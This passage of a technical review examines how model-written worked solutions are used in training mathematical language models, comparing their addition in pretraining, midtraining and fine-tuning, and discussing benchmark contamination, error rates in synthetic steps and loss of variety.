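In "response diversification", a model received a question with its solution and wrote two different solutions, and the team kept one that reached the correct answer. In "query expansion", a model turned the question and answer into a statement and wrote a new question from that statement. For example, the history-class problem could become a question that gives the 24 boys and the ratio and asks for the size of the class. The model then solved the new question and judged its own solution.

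The other two methods deliberately put mistakes into the text. "Retrospective enhancement" inserted a later step too early, followed by a marker that signals a return to the right place. In the class problem, a solution might multiply by 6 before finding the 4 groups. In "tutorship amplification", a weaker model attempted the problem and a stronger one checked its work. If the attempt was wrong, the stronger model pointed out the mistaken step, corrected it and finished the solution. For example, the weaker model might take 6/9 of 60, and the stronger one would explain that boys are 6 out of 15, not 6 out of 9, and continue to 24.

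The team added each set of examples to the same control data and continued pretraining Llama 2 7B:

| Added examples | Examples (millions) | Tokens (billions) | GSM8K | MATH | Four-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.84% | 20.12% | 39.50% |
| Response diversification | 14.0 | 6.82 | 52.99% | 23.22% | 41.30% |
| Query expansion | 24.5 | 4.78 | 51.25% | 23.08% | 42.67% |
| Retrospective enhancement | 14.7 | 5.04 | 45.11% | 21.72% | 39.12% |
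| Tutorship amplification | 11.9 | 13.90 | 64.44% | 35.88% | 50.60% |

Tutorship amplification gained 11.1 points on average, more than three times as much as any other method, but it also added two to three times as many tokens. It gained 0.80 points per billion added tokens, compared with 0.66 for query expansion and 0.26 for response diversification. Extra data usually helps less and less, so tutorship amplification may well be the best of the four methods, but establishing that would require a test with equal amounts of text. Its examples were also much longer, at about 1,160 tokens each against 200 to 490 for the others, and the same team had found that long solutions helped more than short ones.

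Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to check its own work or, more simply, that the corrected solutions gave it more practice in applying knowledge. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish the two. The failure of retrospective enhancement gives the self-checking explanation some support. The team thinks that a model would seldom make mistakes like the artificially misplaced steps, whereas a weak model's errors are real ones.

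### What recent mixtures contain

These methods now supply a large part of some training mixtures. When Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models on MegaMath, 10% of the mixture was question-answer pairs, 25% was steps paired with programs, and 2.5% was code that a model had translated into Python. Another 35% was web text that a model had cleaned and reorganised, so a language model had processed almost three quarters of the mixture.

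In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a mathematical model of the same name, with a billion parameters, from scratch on about 236 billion tokens. Problems with solutions made up 46% of the mixture, with some of the solutions written by people and some by models. Another 19% was model-written textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. The remaining 35% was filtered web text, about two fifths of which models had rewritten. Language models therefore wrote or rewrote at least a third of the mixture and at most 79%, depending on how many of the solutions they wrote.

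The base model scored 80.5% on GSM8K, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, which trained on 25 times as many tokens. This comparison is rough because the two teams tested their models differently and Limite is a specialized model. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Limite scored 94.0% on the 2026 edition of AIME. The team also changed the network's design and the training method, so it's unclear how much the solutions contributed to these results.

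### Do models still need human sources?

There is a good case that model-written text has replaced teaching material. In the MathPile experiments, the mostly model-written textbooks were the only source that improved Mistral on all six tests. Limite's mixture includes a category of model-written teaching material. A developer who can generate a million explanations of ratios has less reason to copy them from Khan Academy, whose terms forbid copying.

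The methods above still depend on human sources for their problems. Chen and colleagues' four methods produced 30.5 billion tokens, more than four times as much text as their original collection. But only query expansion produced new questions, which were variations on old ones, and it supplied 16% of those tokens. The other three methods wrote more solutions to the same problems. MegaMath and SwallowMath also start from exercises already posted online.

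Existing problems also come with answers, which response diversification needs to tell good solutions from bad ones. Fujii and colleagues started from existing program code instead of generating it from scratch, because they would have needed a varied list of topics and knew of no established way to make one. A team that generates mathematics from scratch has a similar problem.

Models thus now write many of the steps, while the questions and many of the answers still come from people. If that is right, a school publisher's exercises would now be valuable mainly for their range and reliable answers, and the quality of the explanations would matter less. None of these teams tested this by comparing training on teachers' solutions with training on models' solutions to the same problems. They mostly compared model-written text with web pages, which are a weaker baseline than a good textbook.

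### Wrong steps

Several of these methods show the model the answer before it writes the steps. Wang and colleagues point out that explaining an answer is often easier than producing one, so the model should reach fewer wrong results. But a correct final answer is then only weak evidence that the steps are correct, because the model was given the answer.

In its thoughts about n³ + 100, the model writes that the remainder of −900 must be zero for the division to work, and a little later that n + 10 must divide 900. The first statement is false. If it were true, no value of n would work, because −900 is never zero. The answer is still 890, as in the original document. In another printed example, a commentary on a news item about a rediscovered bird, the model wrongly writes that pheasants are usually flightless and that pigeons are flightless too.

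New questions have the opposite problem, because nobody has an answer to compare with. In query expansion, the model has to judge its own work. Suppose it gets a share e of the new solutions wrong, and its check rejects a share c of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The share of wrong solutions among those that remain is

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

If a fifth of the solutions are wrong and the check catches half of the wrong ones, 11% of the remaining solutions are wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that such undetected errors limited the gains from query expansion and response diversification, but they give no error rates.

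For Limite, Prignano and colleagues drew random samples from each source and had a language model look for clear mistakes. For problems with solutions, the model also solved the problem independently and compared its answer with the stated one. The team then chose which sources to include based on their estimated error rates. This filters out bad sources but doesn't remove the errors in the sources that are included.

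It is unclear how much these errors matter. Wang and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the thoughts for Llama 3.2 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model scores 83.1% on MATH-500 against 93.5% for the larger one, so it probably makes more mistakes. Yet the Llama model trained on its thoughts scored higher, at 75.5% instead of 72.0%. The team suggests that a smaller model's reasoning may be easier to learn from. Every model in this comparison was also fine-tuned later, which may have undone some of the errors' effects. None of these teams trained the same model on the same solutions with different numbers of errors, which would test the question directly.

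### Loss of variety

A single model writing billions of tokens will repeat the same patterns. All three thought texts that Wang and colleagues print begin with "Okay, so I", whether the subject is divisibility, a computer science course or the bird. Such text varies far more than the Mathematica problems in AMPS, but it is repetitive in a similar way, and training on AMPS alone ruined Mistral's test scores.

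Fujii and colleagues found a drawback of uniformity when they rewrote program code. Their first rewriting stage gave all functions names in the standard Python style. A model trained on the result lost about 10 points on MBPP, a programming test, because MBPP requires functions with unusual names and the model changed them to standard ones. Its scores on two other tests rose, so its programming ability had probably not declined. Rewriting mathematical text could create similar habits, such as a preference for one method or notation. The team warns that its collections may reflect the solution strategies Llama 3.3 tends to use, as well as any bias in the original pages towards certain kinds of problem.

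Attempts to add variety have had modest results so far. Zhou and colleagues combined solutions from two different models, partly for this reason, but did not measure the effect. Wang and colleagues told their model to focus on a randomly chosen point in each document, so that the thoughts would differ more. This raised the MATH-500 score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, and most other scores changed little. None of these experiments used more than about 100 billion training tokens, so any harm from repetition might show up only in longer runs.

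Prignano and colleagues kept web text in Limite's mixture mainly for its varied language, so that the model would understand problems phrased in different ways. The model still performs poorly on anything other than mathematics, and may misinterpret an ordinary request or replace it with a similar-looking mathematical problem.

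## Adding solutions in pretraining or in fine-tuning

A team with a few billion tokens of worked solutions can mix them into pretraining or keep them for supervised fine-tuning. The loss function is almost the same at both stages, but the stages differ in how many times the model trains on each solution, how far each training step moves the parameters, and what other text comes between the solutions.

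### The same solutions at two stages

After comparing the solutions with general mathematical text, Chen and colleagues used the same 7.2 billion tokens of solutions to compare adding them in pretraining with adding them in fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Llama 2 on the solutions during continued pretraining. They put another copy through continued pretraining without the solutions, then fine-tuned it on all of them. To keep differences in the ability to finish an answer properly from affecting the comparison, they again used the versions of both models that they had briefly fine-tuned on 1% of the solutions, or 72 million tokens.

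| Solutions in continued pretraining | Solutions in fine-tuning | GSM8K | MATH | GAOKAO | ZHONGKAO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.20% | 9.48% | 8.09% | 30.68% | 19.11% |
| None | 1% | 31.08% | 12.10% | 12.34% | 39.39% | 23.73% |
| None | All | 42.84% | 21.88% | 18.30% | 59.47% | 35.62% |
| All | None | 47.84% | 20.12% | 22.98% | 67.05% | 39.50% |
| All | 1% | 51.40% | 27.10% | 25.96% | 69.70% | 43.54% |

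Starting from the 23.73% in the second row, fine-tuning on all the solutions added 11.9 points, about 60% of the 19.8 points that continued pretraining on them added. This share ranged from 44% on GAOKAO to 66% on ZHONGKAO.

The two recipes differed in more than timing. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, peaked at 10⁻⁴ in continued pretraining and fell to 10⁻⁵, while in fine-tuning it started at 10⁻⁵ and fell to 10⁻⁶. Fine-tuning made three passes through the solutions, with the best results usually after about two, whereas continued pretraining probably made three to six passes with other text in between. The reported fine-tuning result was also the best of ten checkpoints, which if anything favors fine-tuning. The gap is probably real for these two recipes, but the comparison doesn't show how much a higher learning rate or some general text in the fine-tuning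 data would have narrowed it.

More fine-tuning data also kept helping. The average was 25.01% with 10% of the solutions, 27.73% with 20% and 31.88% with 50%, and going from half the solutions to all of them added another 3.7 points. If every further doubling added as much, fine-tuning would reach 43.54% with a little over four times the full set of solutions, or about 31 billion tokens. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that fine-tuning uses solutions less efficiently than pretraining, and the results show no sign of a ceiling.

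Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with smaller groups of solutions. The table gives the change from the baseline in points.

| Solutions added | Measured on | In continued pretraining | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 steps | Four-test average | +11.7 | +7.9 |
| 8 or more steps | Four-test average | +22.4 | +10.6 |
| Middle school | ZHONGKAO | +24.0 | +21.6 |
| Middle school | GSM8K | +1.2 | −5.5 |
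| High school | GAOKAO | +14.9 | +8.5 |
| High school | GSM8K | −4.2 | −9.1 |

These figures include the benefit of learning to finish an answer, so they overstate how much fine-tuning improved mathematics. Even so, the long solutions helped less than half as much in fine-tuning as in continued pretraining. The team thinks this may be the main source of the gap between the stages. Fine-tuning on one school level also lowered scores more than continued pretraining did on GSM8K, the test least like the exam questions. A model trained only on high-school solutions gets no further practice with everyday word problems, whereas the rest of the mixture in continued pretraining provides some.

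### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

Chen and colleagues added solutions only after Llama 2 had finished pretraining, so even their early stage came late in the model's training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a study from NVIDIA, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. One model was trained without reasoning data. For the others, 20% of the tokens were problems with written-out solutions in mathematics, science, code and other subjects. Language models wrote most of the solutions.

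The team had two sets of such data. The small set holds long solutions by strong models, averaging over 10,000 tokens each. The large set covers a wider range of problems, but its solutions are less reliable and shorter, at about 550 tokens. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned all the models on the small set.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | GSM8K, base model | MATH-500, base model | Average of the two | MATH-500, fine-tuned | AIME 2024, fine-tuned |
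|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.74% | 34.60% | 47.17% | 69.90% | 8.12% |
| Small, high-quality | 65.20% | 40.00% | 52.60% | 79.05% | 18.33% |
| Large, varied | 82.71% | 68.40% | 75.56% | 87.50% | 35.21% |
| Both | 85.14% | 59.60% | 72.37% | 90.85% | 41.88% |

The team then trained the first and last of these models with reinforcement learning. Afterward, the model pretrained on both sets scored 87.13% on MATH-500 and 45.21% on AIME 2024, against 72.05% and 12.29% for the model without reasoning data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead there is about ten problems.

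Akter and colleagues write that the gap between the two models keeps growing through the later stages. On the mathematics tests it shrank:

| Lead of the model pretrained on both sets (points) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MATH-500 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 21.2 | 17.9 |

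Part of the change on GSM8K is a ceiling effect, since the stronger model had already reached 92.84% after fine-tuning. The model pretrained on both sets fell from 90.85% to 87.13% on MATH-500 during reinforcement learning. The later stages narrowed the gap, but a large lead remained on the hardest exams.

### Whether fine-tuning can catch up

Akter and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that fine-tuning can't make up for reasoning data missing from pretraining. To test this, they doubled the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data. Its average on four mathematics tests (GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME) rose to 48.05%, while the model pretrained on the small set reached 50.52% with the normal amount of fine-tuning data.

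The team compares the 48.05% with a starting score of 34.48%, but the lower figure appears to be an average over three different fine-tuning sets. On the small high-quality set, which the other models used, the same model scored 42.79%. Doubling the data therefore added about 5.3 points in mathematics and closed two thirds of the gap to the model pretrained on the small set. In science it closed the whole gap (40.69% against 40.00%). The best model scored 64.67% in mathematics, and doubling the data closed only a quarter of the gap to it.

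The amounts of data were also very unequal. The other models' pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, and fine-tuning sets are far smaller. If the small set had a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, it would contain 10 billion tokens, so even the doubled fine-tuning data would have been a tenth of the reasoning data in pretraining. Pretraining would also have had to repeat the small set 20 times to reach 200 billion tokens.

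The experiment therefore shows that including a very large amount of reasoning data in pretraining and then fine-tuning works better than fine-tuning alone. It did not test what would have happened if the other model had trained on the same 200 billion tokens after its pretraining.

A fairer test lets a model that first sees the specialist text in fine-tuning train on it for as long as it keeps improving. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) did this with collections of written music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each about 300 million tokens long. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with specialist text making up 0% to 5% of the total. At 5%, the model went through the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until its loss on held-out text stopped falling, and tuned the learning rate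 for each model.

The models with the collection in their pretraining data still finished ahead. For the proofs, their final loss was 1.5% lower, and a model without early exposure needed 1.56 times as much pretraining to match it. The 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure also beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. On a multiple-choice version of MATH, early exposure to the proofs raised scores by up to 6 points.

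Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too specifically. In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes through the collection. In pretraining, the general text around the specialist examples kept the model from memorising them, even after dozens of passes. Early overfitting would fit Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning results, where the best checkpoints came after only two passes. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning data slowed the overfitting on the music collection but did not close the gap.

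The protection has limits, and the team fitted a formula to them. If T is the number of pretraining tokens, the loss on held-out specialist text is roughly

test loss = A × T^(−a) + C + B × T^b

The first two terms are the training loss, which keeps falling during training. The last is the gap between training and test loss, which keeps growing, but more slowly than T because b is below 1. Both exponents and the constants B and C depend on the specialist share. With a larger share, test loss falls faster at first but starts rising sooner. With music at 10% of the mixture, test loss started rising after 50 to 70 billion tokens, or about 17 to 23 passes. Past 240 billion tokens, a share of 2% did best.

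Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens, mixed in anything from none to all of a music collection, and then trained on that collection alone until the held-out loss stopped improving. The final loss was nearly the same however much music was in the pretraining mixture. When they instead fixed the total at one pass through the collection, split between the two stages, the loss was lowest when they saved all of it for the second stage.

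The most likely reason for the disagreement is repetition. Baek and colleagues' models made up to 33 passes over the music in pretraining, while Feng, Ghosal and colleagues allowed at most one pass. Fine-tuning may be able to replace a single early pass, but not many passes mixed in with other data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues' pretraining was also 20 times shorter.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models again, this time on chemistry text, and the models that had been pretrained on the music data forgot less of that data. Mathematics models are often trained further for conversation or coding, so a skill learned only in fine-tuning might fade in the same way. Neither team tested this with worked solutions.

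Only one recent experiment varies when worked solutions are introduced and nothing else, and it is small. Huang and colleagues trained the 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3 for 10,000 steps, and solutions made up 20% of the total tokens in every run. Some runs used only general mathematical text for the first few thousand steps, so the solutions were concentrated in the remaining steps.

| Steps before solutions begin | Share of solutions afterwards | Loss per token on GSM8K solutions |
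|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

The loss rises with every delay, and the team recommends mixing in solutions from the first step. But the increase is trivial for delays up to step 4,000, where the typical probability of the right token falls from 17.5% to 17.0%. The large increases come when solutions make up half or all of the remaining text, shares the team had already found harmful in other runs. The model also saw the later solutions at a lower learning rate. The results therefore give little reason either to delay solutions or to rush them in, provided they stay diluted.

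### Variety early, quality late

Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining benefits most from varied reasoning data and fine-tuning from high-quality data. Their evidence for the pretraining claim comes from the base models, where the large, varied set raised the mathematics average by 28 points and the small one by 5.

The team then fine-tuned the models that had reasoning data in pretraining on each set in turn. The models averaged 58.66% in mathematics after the small high-quality set and 32.28% after the large varied one. Doubling the varied data lowered scores further, from 28.38% to 23.46% for one model.

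"Quality" here seems to mean mostly length. The team fine-tuned the same model on only the longest 2% or so of the solutions in the large set, and its mathematics average went from 28.38% to 60.95%. Three quarters of the selected solutions were mathematical, so the filter changed the mix of subjects as well as the length. The model's instruction-following score fell from 57.61% to 39.87%.

The first half of the rule is harder to establish. The two sets differ in size, range of problems, length of solutions and number of repeats, and any of these could explain why the large one did better in pretraining. Heavy repetition alone may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues found that a small share of solutions helped and a heavily repeated share did not, although the source was equally varied in both cases.

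Some evidence suggests that the benefits of pretraining data can stay hidden until later training. Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained on both sets scored 3 points lower in mathematics than the one pretrained on the large set alone, but after fine-tuning it scored 4 points higher. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) derives a similar effect mathematically, in which diverse and balanced pretraining data builds abilities that do not show until later training activates them. A team that judges pretraining mixtures only by the base model's scores could therefore choose the wrong mixture.

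Applying the rule to teachers' solutions is an inference, because the data was mostly model-written and no run isolated educational material. The Khan Academy solutions in Galactica's training data averaged about 390 tokens, closer in length to the solutions in the large varied set than to the 10,000-token solutions that worked in fine-tuning. But they covered only 693 types of exercise, which is not much variety. If the rule holds, such solutions would be useful in pretraining as part of a varied mix, but a poor choice as the only fine-tuning data for competition problems.

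### Between pretraining and fine-tuning

Midtraining, the last stretch of pretraining on a richer mixture, is a compromise between the two, and may be the best place to add very small collections. When Baek and colleagues cut their music collection to 30 million tokens, the longer runs that mixed it in from the start overfitted. Pretraining on general text for 180 billion tokens and then putting 1% music into the last 20 billion, about seven passes over the collection, worked better. With only 3 million tokens of music, even this schedule repeated the data too much.

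The Khan Academy part of AMPS has roughly 39 million tokens by Galactica's average, about the size of the music notation collection that did better when added late. But music notation is very different from school mathematics, and general web text already contains many solved exercises. These differences might change whether it is better to add the data early or late.

Midtraining also affects how well reinforcement learning works afterwards. In the OctoThinker experiments, Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The model learned to give a boxed answer first and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its performance improved little or even got worse. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size improved steadily under the same training. Llama still repeated itself in this way after midtraining on FineMath pages, but midtraining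 on better-cleaned mathematical pages brought significant gains.

Adding short worked solutions to those cleaned pages gave no benefit after reinforcement learning until the team also included a little general instruction data, in a mixture of 89% web pages, 10% solutions and 1% instructions. With this mixture, the model trained on short solutions pulled ahead after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning. It is not obvious why 1% of instructions should matter so much, but they may teach the model to treat a question as something to answer, which solutions in a web corpus do not necessarily do.

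Wang and colleagues also found that longer midtraining often improved scores after reinforcement learning without changing the base model's scores much. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports a similar result for midtraining on text with added thoughts. Models trained this way outperformed models trained on the plain text. The full recipe included a round of reinforcement learning during midtraining, and after the final reinforcement learning its average score was 0.38, a 3.2-fold improvement.

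Extra mathematics in pretraining can partly replace fine-tuning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to 1-billion-parameter models partway through pretraining, some of which they had first fine-tuned on solutions. On MATH, the models that skipped fine-tuning scored well below the fine-tuned ones throughout. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the original 50 billion improved these models considerably and narrowed the gap. The added text was not all worked solutions, so the result supports adding mathematics to pretraining in general rather than worked solutions in particular.

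For a controlled look at how to divide the effort, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, worked with artificial word problems whose difficulty they could set by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then spent a fixed budget on problems with 11 to 14, either by midtraining on the solutions or by reinforcement learning. To compare costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

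tokens ≈ 5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × length of each attempt

Reinforcement learning on one problem, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens, takes as much compute as training on 20,480 tokens. The compute for a billion tokens of midtraining would therefore cover reinforcement learning on only about 49,000 problems.

The best way to divide the training budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the test problems. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, midtraining with little or no reinforcement learning did best. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than any in the training data, it was better to spend most of the budget on reinforcement learning and a modest part on midtraining. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems. An answer counted as correct only if its steps were also right, which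 most benchmarks don't check.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining data made up of an unfamiliar kind of story problem, using very simple examples with only two operations each. When the share was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve such problems. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. Elementary exercises like Khan Academy's might serve the same purpose in a real model by providing basic practice for later training to build on. A web-scale corpus probably already includes such practice for common school topics, in which case the benefit would be limited to the topics it lacks.

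## Test-set overlap and other reasons to doubt a gain

A model that scores higher on GSM8K or MATH after training on worked solutions may not have become better at reasoning. Its training data may have included the test problems or very similar exercises, or it may have learned to write its answers in the form the scoring program expects. Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is a particular risk with worked solutions because MATH consists of competition problems, which also appear with their solutions in contest books and on forums and homework sites.

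### Searching for copies

Wang and colleagues searched their MathPile collection for test questions from six benchmarks, flagging any line identical to one in a test set. They found and deleted 23 MATH questions and two from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, all without answers. These came mainly from Stack Exchange, web pages and textbooks, including books of American competition problems. The same search of OpenWebMath, which consists largely of forum threads, found 195 occurrences of MATH questions and 65 of MMLU questions, many of them repeats.

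If all 195 were different problems and a model solved each one only because of the leak, its MATH score would rise by 3.9 points. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, OpenWebMath raised Llama 2's MATH score by 4.4 points after they removed the overlapping pages, so in the worst case a leak could nearly double such a gain.

The counts are minimums because the search finds only exact copies. One MATH problem is "How many vertical asymptotes does the graph of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) have?" If a website prints "Problem 7" on the same line or writes the fraction with a different LaTeX command, the fingerprints don't match and the search misses the copy. The search also misses paraphrases such as "find the number of vertical asymptotes."

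Other teams look for shared stretches of text. Chen and colleagues dropped every document that shared a stretch of more than 100 bytes with a benchmark's training or test problems. The asymptote question is only about 80 characters long, so this rule catches a copy only if the match continues into the solution. The rule still removed 2,594 documents from OpenWebMath. The team writes that these documents had significantly affected the conclusions of its early experiments, but does not say how.

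Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, used a stricter rule of ten matching words in a row on solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum. They point out that word-matching rules don't reliably catch rephrased questions. Using a language model to find paraphrases can produce many false alarms.

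*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva, reports an early check for test-set overlap. The researchers took the 100 MATH questions that the model answered most confidently and used a program to score their similarity to passages in the training data. They read the 500 closest passages and found no contamination. Reading can catch paraphrases, but only among the passages the program selects.

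### How much a leak raises scores

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly by pretraining models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained with no copies. At about 100 copies, they jumped to the ceiling.

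The gain disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The contaminated models then solved at most two of the 5,000 problems (0.04%). However, models this small can hardly solve competition problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would also learn something general from leaked solutions.

A hundred copies of the test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data. Leaked problems would make up a much smaller share of a web-scale collection. But larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so the threshold might be lower for a model with billions of parameters.

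It took much less contamination to affect the loss on the test solutions than to affect the score. A single copy brought the loss below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a clean model could reach with unlimited training. This is a reason for caution about the mixing experiments by Huang and colleagues, who measured loss on GSM8K solutions and did not report accuracy. A few leaked solutions could lower that loss without helping the model answer more questions.

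The timing of a leak matters too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the effect of inserting the correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into pretraining data. The effect grew with the number of repetitions and faded as training continued on other text. A leak in midtraining or fine-tuning, where developers often add worked solutions, is therefore likely to inflate scores more than one early in pretraining.

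Fine-tuning a model on the tests themselves gives a rough idea of how much overlap can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies each of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. On AIME 2025 the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, so the model still failed most of the problems it had trained on. A third model, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

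Accidental overlap seems to matter less. *Llemma* (2023) compares a 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH problems that do and don't share 30 consecutive words with its training data. On the hardest problems, the model solved 6.08% of the overlapping ones and 6.39% of the others. On problems of middle difficulty, the figures were 30.36% and 26.88%, but only 56 of these problems overlapped, so the first figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

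A few copies of test problems in a large web collection probably add little to a score. A small collection of solutions is riskier because the model trains on it repeatedly. In Chen and colleagues' run on solutions alone, the model went through the collection almost nine times, so it would have seen any test problem that the filter missed almost nine times.

### Asking a model to finish the question

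Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test question and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
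| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. Given only the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama continued the same opening with a different question. The Qwen models could not complete questions from the newest tests, which suggests that they had memorised questions from the older tests.

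This makes Qwen's gains on old tests hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 but gave no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic. In the OctoThinker experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model responded much better to reinforcement learning than a Llama model of the same size. Memorised test problems may explain part of that difference, but the OctoThinker team attributes it to better mathematical pretraining, which could also be right.

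Contamination estimates depend heavily on the method. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, the older baseline model. By this measure Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is heavily contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found little sign of contamination in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal for GSM8K vanished when the researchers kept the wording and redefined the arithmetic operators.

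### Practice on similar exercises

Removing copies of test questions from the training data can still leave problems that closely resemble them. When Chen and colleagues added high-school solutions to continued pretraining, the model correctly answered 35 more of the 235 questions on GAOKAO, the Chinese university entrance exam, and about 56 fewer of the roughly 1,300 in GSM8K. Both changes are larger than two standard errors.

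GAOKAO and GSM8K questions are very different. One GAOKAO question defines M as the numbers with x + 2 ≥ 0 and N as those with x − 1 < 0, and asks for the numbers in both sets (−2 ≤ x < 1). A model needs to know set notation and solve two short inequalities. In a GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. To find his profit, a model must realize that the 150% applies to the original price. High-school exercises provide practice for the first question but little for the second.

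Gains from similar exercises can be real, since a model that has learned set notation can use it elsewhere, but its exam score is weak evidence that it can solve word problems. Researchers can check how far a gain extends by running several tests that differ from the training data in different ways. Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on forum solutions posted before 2024. Its accuracy rose from 12.0% to 16.7% on problems posted in 2024, from 47.4% to 54.6% on MATH and from 16.1% to 19.6% on OlympiadBench. The gain extended to new problems, but all three tests consist of competition-style mathematics.

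### Learning to present an answer

Under few-shot scoring, a base model scores higher if it stops after its answer and marks it clearly, and worked solutions demonstrate both. Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much this can raise a score. They took a model that had already trained on all their solutions and briefly fine-tuned it on 1% of them. It then solved 349 more MATH problems, although the fine-tuning probably taught it little new mathematics.

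The choice of prompt can also make a gain look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when given the questions in the company's official chat format. Reinforcement learning with that format then seemed to bring large gains, but it mostly returned scores to what the base models had achieved without the format.

Scoring software can also contain errors. Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's own reference solutions through a widely used test program from the research group EleutherAI, and it marked only about 70% of them correct. They helped its developers fix the error in August 2025 and warn that earlier scores from this part of the program may be wrong. Such an error may affect two models differently if they format their answers differently. Any team can easily check for this problem by running the reference solutions through its scoring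 program.

### Fresh and altered problems

Researchers can avoid leaked questions by writing new ones or altering old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The researchers tested 25 models, found consistently lower accuracy on the new versions, and took this as a sign of weak logical reasoning.

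Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, so they are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. For k templates with m versions each, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent questions as

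k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

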